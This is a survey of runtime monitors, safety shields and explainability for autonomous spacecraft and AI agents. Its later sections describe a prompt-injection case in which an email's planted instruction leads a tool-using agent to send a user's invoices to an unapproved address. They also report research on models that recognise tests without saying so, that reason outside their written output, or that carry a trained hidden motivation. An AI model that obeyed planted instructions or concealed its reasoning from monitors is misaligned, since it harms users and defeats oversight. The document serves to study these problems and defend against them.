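Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021), in *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, also ran R2U2 on recorded data from a rocket that had an accident, and concluded that the monitor would have prevented the accident. This is weaker evidence than a flight, because the team could write the rules knowing what had gone wrong. Another monitor, described in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), runs on a chip in an unmanned aircraft called superARTIS.

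According to R2U2's documentation, each verdict consists of only a rule number, a time and a truth value. The line "0:11,F" means that rule 0 was false from the step after its previous verdict up to step 11. The verdict does not include the values that made the rule false, so the spacecraft has to log them separately. Rules are numbered by their order in the file, so if somebody inserts a new rule at the top, the number of every existing rule changes, and an operator with the old file would read the wrong explanation.

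NASA chose R2U2 for the software that manages its planned Lunar Gateway station. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier added readable rule names for this project, but only the development versions print them (*Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*). The deployed monitor leaves them out to save time and memory. That is reasonable if ground operators keep a copy of the names for each version of the file.

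They also added a third verdict, "inactive", which has the same meaning as in Brindise and Langbort's method. For example, a rule that only one task may use a shared resource is inactive while the resource is idle.

A monitor can itself contain errors. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 and proved its operators correct by hand. The proofs revealed several errors in earlier versions. In one, a queue with a single slot always appeared empty. The previous version had masked such problems by making every queue two slots longer than necessary. The rewrite also made R2U2 more efficient, reducing an "or" from four instructions to one and an "if … then" from three to two.

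### When the monitor chooses the action

The Copilot monitors on the Langley drones only gave warnings, while CySat-I's software acted after a rule was broken. A monitor can also intervene earlier, by checking each proposed action before it takes effect and replacing unsafe ones. One form of this, called runtime assurance, lets a monitor hand control from complicated software to a simpler fallback that engineers trust. In machine learning, a filter that replaces individual unsafe actions is called a shield.

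In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) built shields for a simulated Earth observation satellite. Every three minutes, a neural network chooses one of four actions: charge, slow the wheels that turn the satellite, take images in mode A, or take images in mode B. The task is to take five acceptable images, alternating between A and B. Under the safety rule, the battery must never fall below 20 percent and the wheels must never exceed 80 percent of their top speed.

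The network learned by trial and error, with rewards that a program derived from the task's LTL formula. The program turns the formula into a small state machine that tracks how many images are done, and it rewards each step forward. When the researchers rewarded only the completed task, the spacecraft was lost in 38.9 percent of the test runs, compared with 1.4 percent when they rewarded each step.

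To build a shield, they divided the satellite's possible conditions into 100 states according to its rotation, wheel speed and charge. For each state and mode, they ran 10,000 simulations to estimate which state would come next. The most far-sighted of their three shields then adds up the risk of each mode:

risk of a mode = sum over next states of (chance of that state × lowest achievable risk from there)

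It rejects a mode if the risk is 5 percent or more. In an invented example, the next state is either "well charged", with a later risk of 1 percent, or "nearly empty", with a later risk of 60 percent.

| Mode | Chance of "well charged" | Chance of "nearly empty" | Risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 90% | 10% | 6.9% | **No** |
| Charging | 99% | 1% | 1.6% | Yes |

A simpler shield that checks only one step ahead would allow the image, because a nearly empty battery does not yet violate the rule. If no mode is safe enough, the shield that checks further ahead selects the mode with the lowest risk. Stricter shields from earlier research, which allow no risk, never found a permissible action for this satellite.

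The researchers tested each combination in 1,000 simulated runs of 90 decisions. The table shows the results without a shield and with the far-sighted shield.

| Training | Shield in the test runs | Task completed | Safety rule broken | Spacecraft lost | Interventions per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Task and safety rule | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
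| Task only | Yes | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Task and safety rule | Yes | 85.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Task and safety rule, with the shield on | Yes | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 49.1 |

The shield made the satellite much safer but somewhat worse at its task. The best compromise was to train the network on the safety rule and add the shield only after training. Networks trained with the shield on came to rely on it, and it then had to override more than half of their actions.

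Even with no losses in 1,000 runs, the true loss rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, and these runs used the same simulator that supplied the shield's probabilities. The three shields also performed almost identically, which Reed and colleagues take as a sign that their 100 states are too coarse, making the shields more cautious than necessary. For instance, the wheel-speed value does not include direction.

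A shield makes it harder to tell why the satellite did something. If the satellite charged its battery instead of photographing a target, the network may have proposed charging, or it may have proposed taking the image and the shield overruled it. The telemetry looks the same in both cases unless the shield records the original proposal.

When the shield did intervene, its record can give a faithful reason, such as that the image carried a risk of 6.9 percent and the limit was 5 percent. But in the fourth row of the table, it intervened in only about 4 percent of decisions. For the rest, the shield can report only that the network's choice passed its check. The rules and risks don't explain why the network chose that mode.

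### Glass Box: a score that is always 1

In *Glass Box at Orbit*, Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026) propose a monitor meant to both enforce and explain its decisions. It would sit between a neural network and the rest of a small satellite, which they estimate would be out of contact for about 86 minutes of each 96-minute orbit. The design exists only in simulation, and they leave hardware measurements to later papers.

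Glass Box tests every proposed action against six constraints:

- Power: generation must exceed consumption by at least 0.5 watts.
- Temperature: it must be between −20 and 70 degrees.
- Collision: the action must keep the probability of a collision below one in 10,000.
- Battery: the charge must be above 20 percent.
- Radiation: the probability of memory errors must be below a limit.
- Confidence: the network's uncertainty about its own output must be below a limit.

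If all six hold, Glass Box approves the action. If one fails, Glass Box blocks the action or, when the failure is less severe, flags it and substitutes a safe default.

There are also seven LTL rules about sequences of events. Some largely repeat the constraints, but others require the monitor to remember earlier events. For example, one rule says that the satellite must report every anomaly within two orbits. Barma and colleagues prove that checking time grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. Their proof assumes that each check uses only current values, so it doesn't cover the rules that need memory.

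Glass Box gives each action it approves an "explainability score" between 0 and 1. The score is the total weight of the constraints that hold, where the weights of all the constraints add up to 1. But Glass Box approves an action only if every constraint holds, so approved actions always score 1 and operators learn nothing from the score.

The score does vary for rejected actions, but it still explains little. In the paper's worked example, the power constraint has a weight of 0.30 and the other five have 0.14 each. A score of 0.70 shows that the power constraint failed, but not by how much. If the score is 0.86, one of the other five failed, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. The design's audit log, which lists each constraint with its values, would be far more useful.

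In that example, the satellite is 47 minutes into its orbit and will enter the Earth's shadow in three minutes. The network proposes to search images for wildfires, which takes 0.52 watts. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts and the satellite already uses 3.70, so the margin would be:

4.20 − 3.70 − 0.52 = −0.02 watts

This is below the required 0.5, so Glass Box flags the task. The values explain the flag better than the score does. Even without the task, the margin is exactly 0.50 watts, so the satellite could not have taken on any extra work at that moment.

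Glass Box then postpones the task by six minutes, to what Barma and colleagues describe as the sunlit period after the eclipse. But the eclipse begins in three minutes, so the satellite would be in the dark at minute 53. Under the paper's power model, the panels would then supply nothing and the margin would be −4.22 watts, making the substitute much worse than the action it replaces. Eclipses in such orbits typically last about half an hour, so the task would have to wait much longer.

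Glass Box would flag the task again if it rechecked it at minute 53. But the power constraint ignores the battery, so it would also fail for a satellite that did nothing except keep itself running. During an eclipse, Glass Box would therefore flag every possible action, including its own safe default. Reed and colleagues' shield avoids this problem because it ranks all the modes by the same measure and can always fall back on the least risky one.

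### What a useful record contains

The wildfire example shows which details an operator would need. The values in the table come from the paper's figures, except for the version numbers, which are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry | What it lets operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Time and situation | Minute 47, eclipse at minute 50 | Place the decision in the orbit |
| Proposed action | Wildfire search, 0.52 watts | See that the monitor overruled the network |
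| Rule and version | Power margin, rule file 12 | Look up the exact formula |
| Values and limit | 4.20 − 3.70 − 0.52 = −0.02 watts, minimum 0.50 | Check the verdict and see how far off it was |
| Other rules | All kept | Know that more power would have been enough |
| Substitute action | Same search at minute 53 | See what the satellite did instead |
| Check of the substitute | Predicted margin −4.22 watts, **fails** | Notice that the delay is too short |
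| Network version and inputs | Version 3, every value the network received | Rerun the network on the ground |

Most of these entries are single numbers, so the record would be tiny compared with an image. The check of the substitute would have exposed the mistake in the paper. This check has to use values predicted for minute 53, because the values at minute 47 don't reflect conditions in the dark.

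The entry for the other rules should cover all of them, even after one has failed. Otherwise operators could miss a second obstacle, such as the storm that would have stopped the rover even with a full battery.

With the last entry, engineers could feed the same inputs to the same network and get the same proposal. They could also change one input, such as the time until the eclipse, and see whether the network still proposed searching for wildfires. If it did, they would know that the approaching eclipse does not affect the network's proposal in this situation, but not why training produced that behavior.

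## Can the decisions of neural networks and language models be explained this way?

If a neural network is small enough, a program can consider all possible changes to its inputs at once and prove which inputs determined the decision. Rerunning a satellite's neural network with a later eclipse time tests only one of those changes.

### Proving which inputs settled a decision

Suppose a learned component decides whether a satellite should charge its battery or photograph a target. It adds 2 points if the battery is low, 1 if an eclipse is near and 1 if the target is cloudy. The satellite charges if the total is at least 2. All three conditions now hold, so the total is 4.

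A set of inputs is a sufficient explanation if holding them at their actual values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. João Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev helped develop such explanations using tools from logic. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a sufficient explanation minimal if removing any one of its inputs would make it insufficient. To find a minimal explanation, a program frees the inputs one at a time, and fixes an input again if freeing it could change the decision. The table shows two possible orders for freeing the inputs.

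| Order | Inputs free to change | Lowest possible total | Will the satellite still charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds first | Clouds | 3 | Yes |
| | Clouds, eclipse | 2 | Yes |
| | Clouds, eclipse, battery | 0 | **Not always**, so fix the battery |
| Battery first | Battery | 2 | Yes |
| | Battery, eclipse | 1 | **Not always**, so fix the eclipse |
| | Battery, clouds | 1 | **Not always**, so fix the clouds |

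The first order gives the explanation "the battery is low", and the second gives "an eclipse is near and the target is cloudy". Both are minimal, but only the first is the smallest possible. Neither shows an operator what to change. With a full battery the total would still be 2, so the satellite would not take the photograph unless the eclipse or the clouds went away too. The rover with both a low battery and a storm had the same problem.

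With three yes-or-no inputs, a program can try all eight combinations. Most networks have continuous inputs, so the program needs a neural network verifier instead. The verifier calculates, layer by layer, limits on the output of each unit in the network over all permitted values of the free inputs. If the score for the actual decision stays above every other score even in the worst case, no permitted change to the free inputs can alter the decision.

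If the limits are too loose for the verifier to reach an answer, it splits the problem into cases. A typical unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the verifier can treat these two cases separately and get tighter limits. Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

VeriX, an earlier program, explains image classifiers this way, one pixel at a time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) sped up the search in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. When the verifier runs out of time on an input, their method marks it "unknown" and lets it vary in later tests, whereas the usual method adds it to the explanation as if it mattered. Letting it vary makes it easier to find changes that alter the decision. In their example with nine inputs, this left one input unsettled instead of two.

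The table shows their average times per image for networks that recognise handwritten digits.

| Units | Permitted change in each pixel's brightness | Usual method | With unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% of the full range | 21 seconds | – |
| 100 | 20% | 48 seconds | – |
| About 24,600 | 25% | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 25% | 4 hours | 74 minutes |

The largest network has 17.2 million parameters, and its times are averages over only three images. For a network of the same design on small colour photographs, one explanation took 7 hours with the usual method and 109 minutes with unknowns. Perseverance's operators, who prepare a whole plan in 6.5 hours on average, could not wait that long for one explanation.

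The explanations were also hard to use. For the digits, the explanation of the largest network's decision included 457 of the image's 784 pixels, and the verifier had found a decision-changing alternative for only 207 of them. The guarantee applies only to the permitted changes, and a shadow across a rover's camera could easily darken pixels by more than 25 percent. Researchers had also trained this network to resist small changes, which generally makes verification easier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) confirms that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

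The method is more promising for a controller that reads a few sensors, because such a controller can be much smaller than an image classifier. The explanation is faithful in one important respect, because the proof is about the network that made the decision. However, it identifies the inputs that determined the decision without showing how the network calculated the decision from them.

### Replacing the network with something readable

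Engineers can instead replace the network with a model that people can read, such as a short program or a decision tree, which reaches its decision through a series of questions. To make a tree for a satellite, they could run the trained network in thousands of simulated situations, record its choices and fit a tree to them. The tree might begin, "Is the battery below 30 percent? If so, charge. If not, is the target in view?"

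If the network still controls the satellite and the tree only explains it, some explanations will be wrong. If the two agree on 97 percent of decisions, then in a run of 90 decisions, like those in Reed and colleagues' simulations, the tree would explain an action the network did not take about three times. Operators tend to ask about unusual decisions, and the tree, as a simple copy of the network, is probably least accurate on those. Even when the two choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons.

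If the tree controls the satellite, its answers are faithful, and engineers can check it against a specification far more easily than they could check the network. But they lose whatever the network did better. When the tree chooses differently from the network, it can also take the satellite into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it has no examples to follow. A larger tree copies the network more closely, and each decision still follows a single path through it, but nobody could read the whole tree to look for mistakes.

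A neural additive model is a compromise that uses a separate small network for each input and adds up the results, so engineers can plot how each input affects the total. The satellite's point system is a simple example. Each input can lower the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are, so the smallest explanation is easy to find. A program sorts the inputs by how much they can lower the total, frees the least important ones first, and uses binary search to find where to stop. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the number of verifier checks grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, so a model with 1,000 inputs would need roughly ten checks instead of a thousand.

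Additive models cannot express some relationships between inputs. For example, a turn may speed up one of a satellite's wheels if the wheel is spinning in the same direction as the turn, and slow it down otherwise. The effect depends on whether the two directions match, so a model can't capture it by adding a separate score for each direction. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reports that models which allow such combinations are substantially more accurate. It also proves that finding the smallest explanations for these models belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete problems.

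### Checking a route without explaining it

People can sometimes check a decision well enough to act on it without knowing how the system reached it. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written on Earth.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the drive. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed images from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, then critiqued and revised it. It wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

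The engineers then reviewed the route and made minor changes. The drivers split the route more precisely at one narrow corridor, where ground-level photographs that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers also ran them through a simulated rover and, JPL reports, checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

None of these checks required explaining why Claude chose a particular waypoint. The mission uses the same simulation every day, and it works the same way whoever wrote the commands. The engineers could rely on it because they had time to reject the route before sending it to the rover, and oversight became limited only once the rover started driving.

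The simulation was not a proof, which would cover every drive that the model allows. The 500,000 variables show how much the engineers examined in the simulated drive, not how many different drives they tried. Even a proof could be wrong about Mars if the model was. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) describes how the rover's planners expected an easy climb on a slope called Summerland Trail because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground they had crossed before. But the soil gave the wheels very little traction, and many drives ended in faults. A simulation that assumed firmer soil would have made the same mistake.

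The success of the two drives is also limited evidence about the waypoints, because Perseverance can detect hazards and steer around them by itself. Up to 11 December 2025, it had never driven more than about 93 metres in one sol by only following a path sent from Earth, so it must have assessed the terrain itself for more than half of each drive.

If a scientist asked why the route passed to the left of a boulder rather than the right, the engineers could simulate the other route and might find that it was steeper. That would justify the choice, but it would not show that Claude chose the left because of the slope.

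### Language models that write specifications

Language models can also help write the rules that engineers check a system against. They are now the most common way to automatically translate English into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

Reported accuracy varies greatly with the logic and the method. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) cites an earlier system for CTL, a logic of branching futures. That system's specially trained model got 46.4 percent of formulas right, while a language model given only a few examples in its prompt got 2 percent.

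Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, did much better on 79 requirements from real spacecraft control systems. They found that general-purpose models often misread such documents, because a phrase may refer to a variable defined in a table elsewhere, and "switches from one mode to another" contains an unstated "at the next step". Their software works in three stages:

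1. It extracts whole paragraphs of requirements, and the tables that define the spacecraft's signals.
2. A language model rewrites each requirement as a structured sentence, with fields much like those of FRETISH. A data dictionary, built partly by experts, replaces technical phrases with the names of program variables.
3. Fixed rules, with no language model, turn the sentence into LTL.

The formulas had a precision of 85 percent and a recall of 88 percent. If a project needed 100 formulas, the software would produce about 88 of them, along with about 16 wrong ones that somebody would have to find.

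Such an error is easy to miss, and the paper itself contains one. One requirement applies once a satellite has rotated slowly for 44.8 seconds, which the software tracks with a counter. The paper's text says the counter must be above 44.8 seconds, but its table of examples says 44.8 or less. Under the second version, the satellite could leave the mode that slows its rotation before it was stable, and a monitor using that formula would report that the satellite had followed the rule.

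Newcomb and Ochoa had six general-purpose models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from ordinary English into formulas. Each model translated each requirement five times, for a total of 450 formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that such models are becoming viable assistants for this work without special training. Newer models have since replaced several of the ones they tested.

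One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If three of a model's five formulas are correct, pass@1 is 60 percent but pass@3 is 100 percent, because any three of the five include a correct one. The engineer still has to recognise a correct formula. Agreement between attempts isn't enough to identify one, since a model could write the "upon" version of the battery rule all five times when the engineer meant "whenever".

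Newcomb and Ochoa also had the models explain in English which part of each formula came from which part of the requirement. This makes a formula easier to review, but a model that has misread the requirement may repeat the error in its explanation. Example traces, like the ones FRET plots, are a more independent check because a program computes them from the formula.

### Formal rules for software agents

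A language model can also work as an agent that calls software tools, for instance to read email, search files or send messages. It has no stored plans or guards that engineers could inspect, but its tool calls form a trace that a monitor can check against rules.

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for such rules. When a rule's conditions hold, the software can take an action that engineers chose in advance. It can also tell the model that its planned action would break the rule and have it plan a different action.

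Most defences of this type examine one call at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). An attacker can get around them by planting an instruction in an email that leads the agent through a series of ordinary steps. The table shows an invented case in which the user allows the agent to read email, search files, and send documents only to addresses they have approved.

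| Step | Tool call | Is this tool allowed? | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read an email that contains a planted instruction | Yes | kept |
| 2 | Search the user's files for invoices | Yes | kept |
| 3 | Send the invoices to an address in the email | Yes | **broken** |

For every address a, the rule is:

G(send(a) → (true S approved(a)))

Because "true" holds at every step, the part in brackets means the user approved the address now or at an earlier step. LTL cannot express "for every address", so the study uses a richer logic, metric first-order temporal logic, and an existing monitor called MonPoly.

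The monitor must reach its verdict before the agent sends the invoices in order to stop them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) therefore allows rules to refer only to tool outputs from earlier steps. The trace must also contain the facts that a rule mentions. The monitor could not check this rule if the trace recorded the messages but not the user's approvals. One purpose of the 2026 study is to find out whether existing security benchmarks record enough information for such rules.

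The monitor blocked the message because the user never approved the address, so giving that as the explanation is faithful. But like a satellite's shield, the monitor can't explain why the model proposed the action. The planted instruction came first in the trace, but that doesn't prove it was the cause. Engineers could test this by rerunning the agent several times without the instruction, since a language model's output can vary between runs.

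### Are a model's own reasons faithful?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and all of them can produce a plausible explanation afterwards. Asking the model would be much simpler, but unlike a BDI agent's log, the text it writes is not a direct record of the choice. Something in the model's internal activity can influence what it does without appearing in the reasons it gives.

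Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that a model's written reasons can leave things out. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and looked for signs that the model had identified a situation as a test. They found such signs 16 percent of the time in an evaluation that checks whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned a test. The signs also appeared on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

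This matters if engineers want to know why a model left the files alone. The explanation "Deleting them could harm the user" may be true but incomplete. If the model behaved well partly because the situation looked like a test, it might behave differently in real use. The percentages show that the information was present, but not that it affected the decision.

The problem may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

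Engineers can still treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. If Claude had written that its route went left to avoid a boulder, they could remove the boulder from the image and request new routes. If the new routes usually went right, the boulder probably mattered. If they still went left, the stated reason might be false, or another reason, such as a steep slope on the right, might have been enough by itself.

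### Reading a network's internal activity

Other researchers look for reasons inside the network. The most ambitious aim is to explain completely how its parts produce its behaviour, which would come closest to the explicit plans of a BDI agent. In 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that people needed a few hours to understand the mechanisms found for a prompt of only tens of words.

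Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that aim but has shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account has been difficult to achieve, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

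Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic about full explanations. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent were. Even if the hypothesis is right, explaining a decision also requires working out how large numbers of neurons acted together.

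A natural language autoencoder, the translation tool behind the 16 and 26 percent figures, avoids that work. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns a snapshot of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into text. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry much of the information in the numbers.

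Anthropic tested the tool on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator that used the tool identified the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without access to the training data that caused it. Investigators without the tool succeeded in less than 3 percent of attempts, so the tool clearly helped, but most attempts with it still failed.

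A close reconstruction also does not guarantee that the text means what a reader takes it to mean. The training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool sometimes invents details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original text. Readers can catch that mistake by checking the original, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

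In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) show why confirmation is necessary. The title refers to a study in which a statistical error made a brain scanner appear to detect social emotions in a dead fish. Several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For example, an engineer could apply the same tool to an untrained network and see whether its explanations look just as convincing.

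Text produced this way gives an inferred reason, not a recorded one. Producing it also takes a lot of computation. The tool writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each snapshot, so at 300 per snapshot, translating every step of a 10,000-step transcript would produce three million. Engineers could instead rerun the model on Earth, as they do with Perseverance's scheduler, and translate only the moments they wanted to ask about. The spacecraft would then not have to run the tool or send its internal activity home, but the rerun would have to reproduce the original decision.

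## Do people understand formal explanations, and when do these mislead?

A faithful explanation is of little use to an operator who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic, but they rarely test this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim without testing it on anyone except their own authors.

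An explanation can succeed in at least four ways: people may like it, trust the system more, predict what the system will do, or catch the system's errors. Prediction and catching errors matter most when oversight is limited, because operators have to write the next plan and notice if something went wrong with the previous one. Liking and trust are easier to measure, since researchers can ask people for ratings.

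### Judging a robot by its rules

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue robot has to bring a flag home without running into any red robots. For each case, participants saw a starting map and an STL specification. They could answer that the specification was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win), that no plan could obey it, or that some plan could obey it and still lose.

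An invented specification shows why this is difficult:

G[0,30] ¬near_red ∧ F[0,30] has_flag

One specification requires the robot to never be near a red robot for 30 steps and to have the flag at some point. The specification is invalid because it does not require the robot to bring the flag home, even though it is easy to picture a robot that obeys it and wins.

Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing at random among three answers. However, half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent.

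Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An operator who checked a rover's rules this way would tend to miss flaws that allow the rover to fail.

The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, as English text with one condition per line, and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

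A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples first. Fifty-five adults each judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming near a red player. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid. The table leaves out eight participants who gave up and four who thought aloud as they worked, whose results the researchers did not analyse with the rest.

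| Group | Task before answering | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples | Draw runs that obey the specification | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | The same, but a runtime monitor rejects runs that disobey | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, even though the extra work roughly doubled the time. The overall average of 65 percent is not clearly better than the earlier 45 percent, because guessing between two answers scores 50 percent. The earlier tendency to answer "valid" was not significant this time.

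The drawings help explain the mistakes. Participants had to draw one run that obeyed the specification and lost to answer "invalid", or three that obeyed it and won to answer "valid". One losing run proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning runs are very little evidence that it is valid. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it than those who answered correctly, so they could apply the rules and still miss the run that lost. One participant used a better strategy and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is close to how a model checker looks for a counterexample.

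These tasks require people to consider every possible run, but an explanation of a decision usually concerns only one. People seem to do better with single runs. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew LTL judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula, and they were right more often than Siu and colleagues' participants. Still, when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs of the same difficulty with traces that violated the formula.

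Even people with no training in logic can use it well with a suitable interface. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface for asking questions about an agent that drives among other cars. Participants could write queries in a version of LTL for finite traces and interpret the results accurately. But some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored the constraints in a query, which would be a serious mistake with a safety rule.

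### Which explanations people like and trust

In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how useful and natural they found explanations of 11 actions in cooking pancakes. Ten people saw the goal behind each action, ten saw the belief that made the action possible, and ten saw what the agent would do next. For stirring, these might be "to make batter", "because the flour is in the bowl" and "so that I can pour it". Goals were rated slightly higher on average, but the best type of explanation depended on the action.

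Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, studied 38 people and also found a preference for explanations that give the robot's intention. They suggest people may have preferred these only because they were longer and more detailed. Luckcuck and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that an explanation can compensate for mildly undesirable behaviour. This is good if the behaviour was justified, but if a fault caused it, the operator might be less likely to report the fault.

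Before building anything, researchers can also ask people what they want to know. For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022), Taylor, Jay and colleagues presented scenarios to 16 people with a stake in nuclear facilities, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things. Such interviews can show what an explanation should contain, but not whether it would help anyone decide better.

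Winikoff measured liking and trust separately in the 2026 study of contrastive explanations. The analysis covered 104 people, who read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

When asked directly, participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. But the group that received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than the group that received full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. The contrastive group also reported better understanding in one of the six scenarios. This is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the usual threshold have a 26 percent chance of producing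 at least one false positive.

A contrastive explanation can leave out what people want to know. In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation covered only why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, an alternative participants had probably never considered, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

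In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. The lower confidence counts as a failure because the systems in the study were trustworthy. It would be an improvement if the system were faulty, so a trust rating means little unless one knows whether the system deserved trust.

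Operators of underwater vehicles, like spacecraft operators, have limited and often unreliable contact with their vehicles. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, showed 21 specialists videos of a mission in which an operator asks questions such as why the vehicle is spiralling upwards. The answer might be that it is fixing its position by GPS or moving to a safe depth. The specialists were in three groups of seven, and each group saw a different style of answer.

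| Style | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.3 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.0 | 68% |
| Several brief reasons | 5.9 | 72% |

People gave significantly higher ratings for understanding when they saw several brief reasons, but the differences in trust were not significant. In one video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. This seemed to bother people who had seen only one reason, since the system appeared inconsistent. Operators of a spacecraft whose telemetry arrives in pieces could have the same experience.

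The researchers built the model that produced the explanations by having an expert talk through videos of missions, so the reasons it gives are inferred rather than taken from the vehicle's own software. This makes the confidence levels attached to them ("medium" or "high") important. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* also uses simplified models that approximate a robot's software, so its explanations could be clear to operators but inaccurate about how the robot makes decisions.

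In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), people watched videos of a remote inspection robot that failed to complete its mission. Including the history of events in an explanation increased trust and helped people keep an accurate idea of what the robot was doing, but only if the explanation also gave the context. Some explanations without enough context made people overconfident.

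The table compares what these studies measured.

| Study | Measures | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Correct judgements of rules, preferred format | Predicting, catching errors in rules, liking |
| Hurley and colleagues | Correct judgements of rules | Predicting, catching errors in rules |
| Broekens and colleagues | Usefulness and naturalness | Liking |
| Stange and Kopp | Ratings of the robot's behaviour | Mainly liking |
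| Winikoff | Preference, trust, self-rated understanding, belief that the system acted correctly | Liking, trust |
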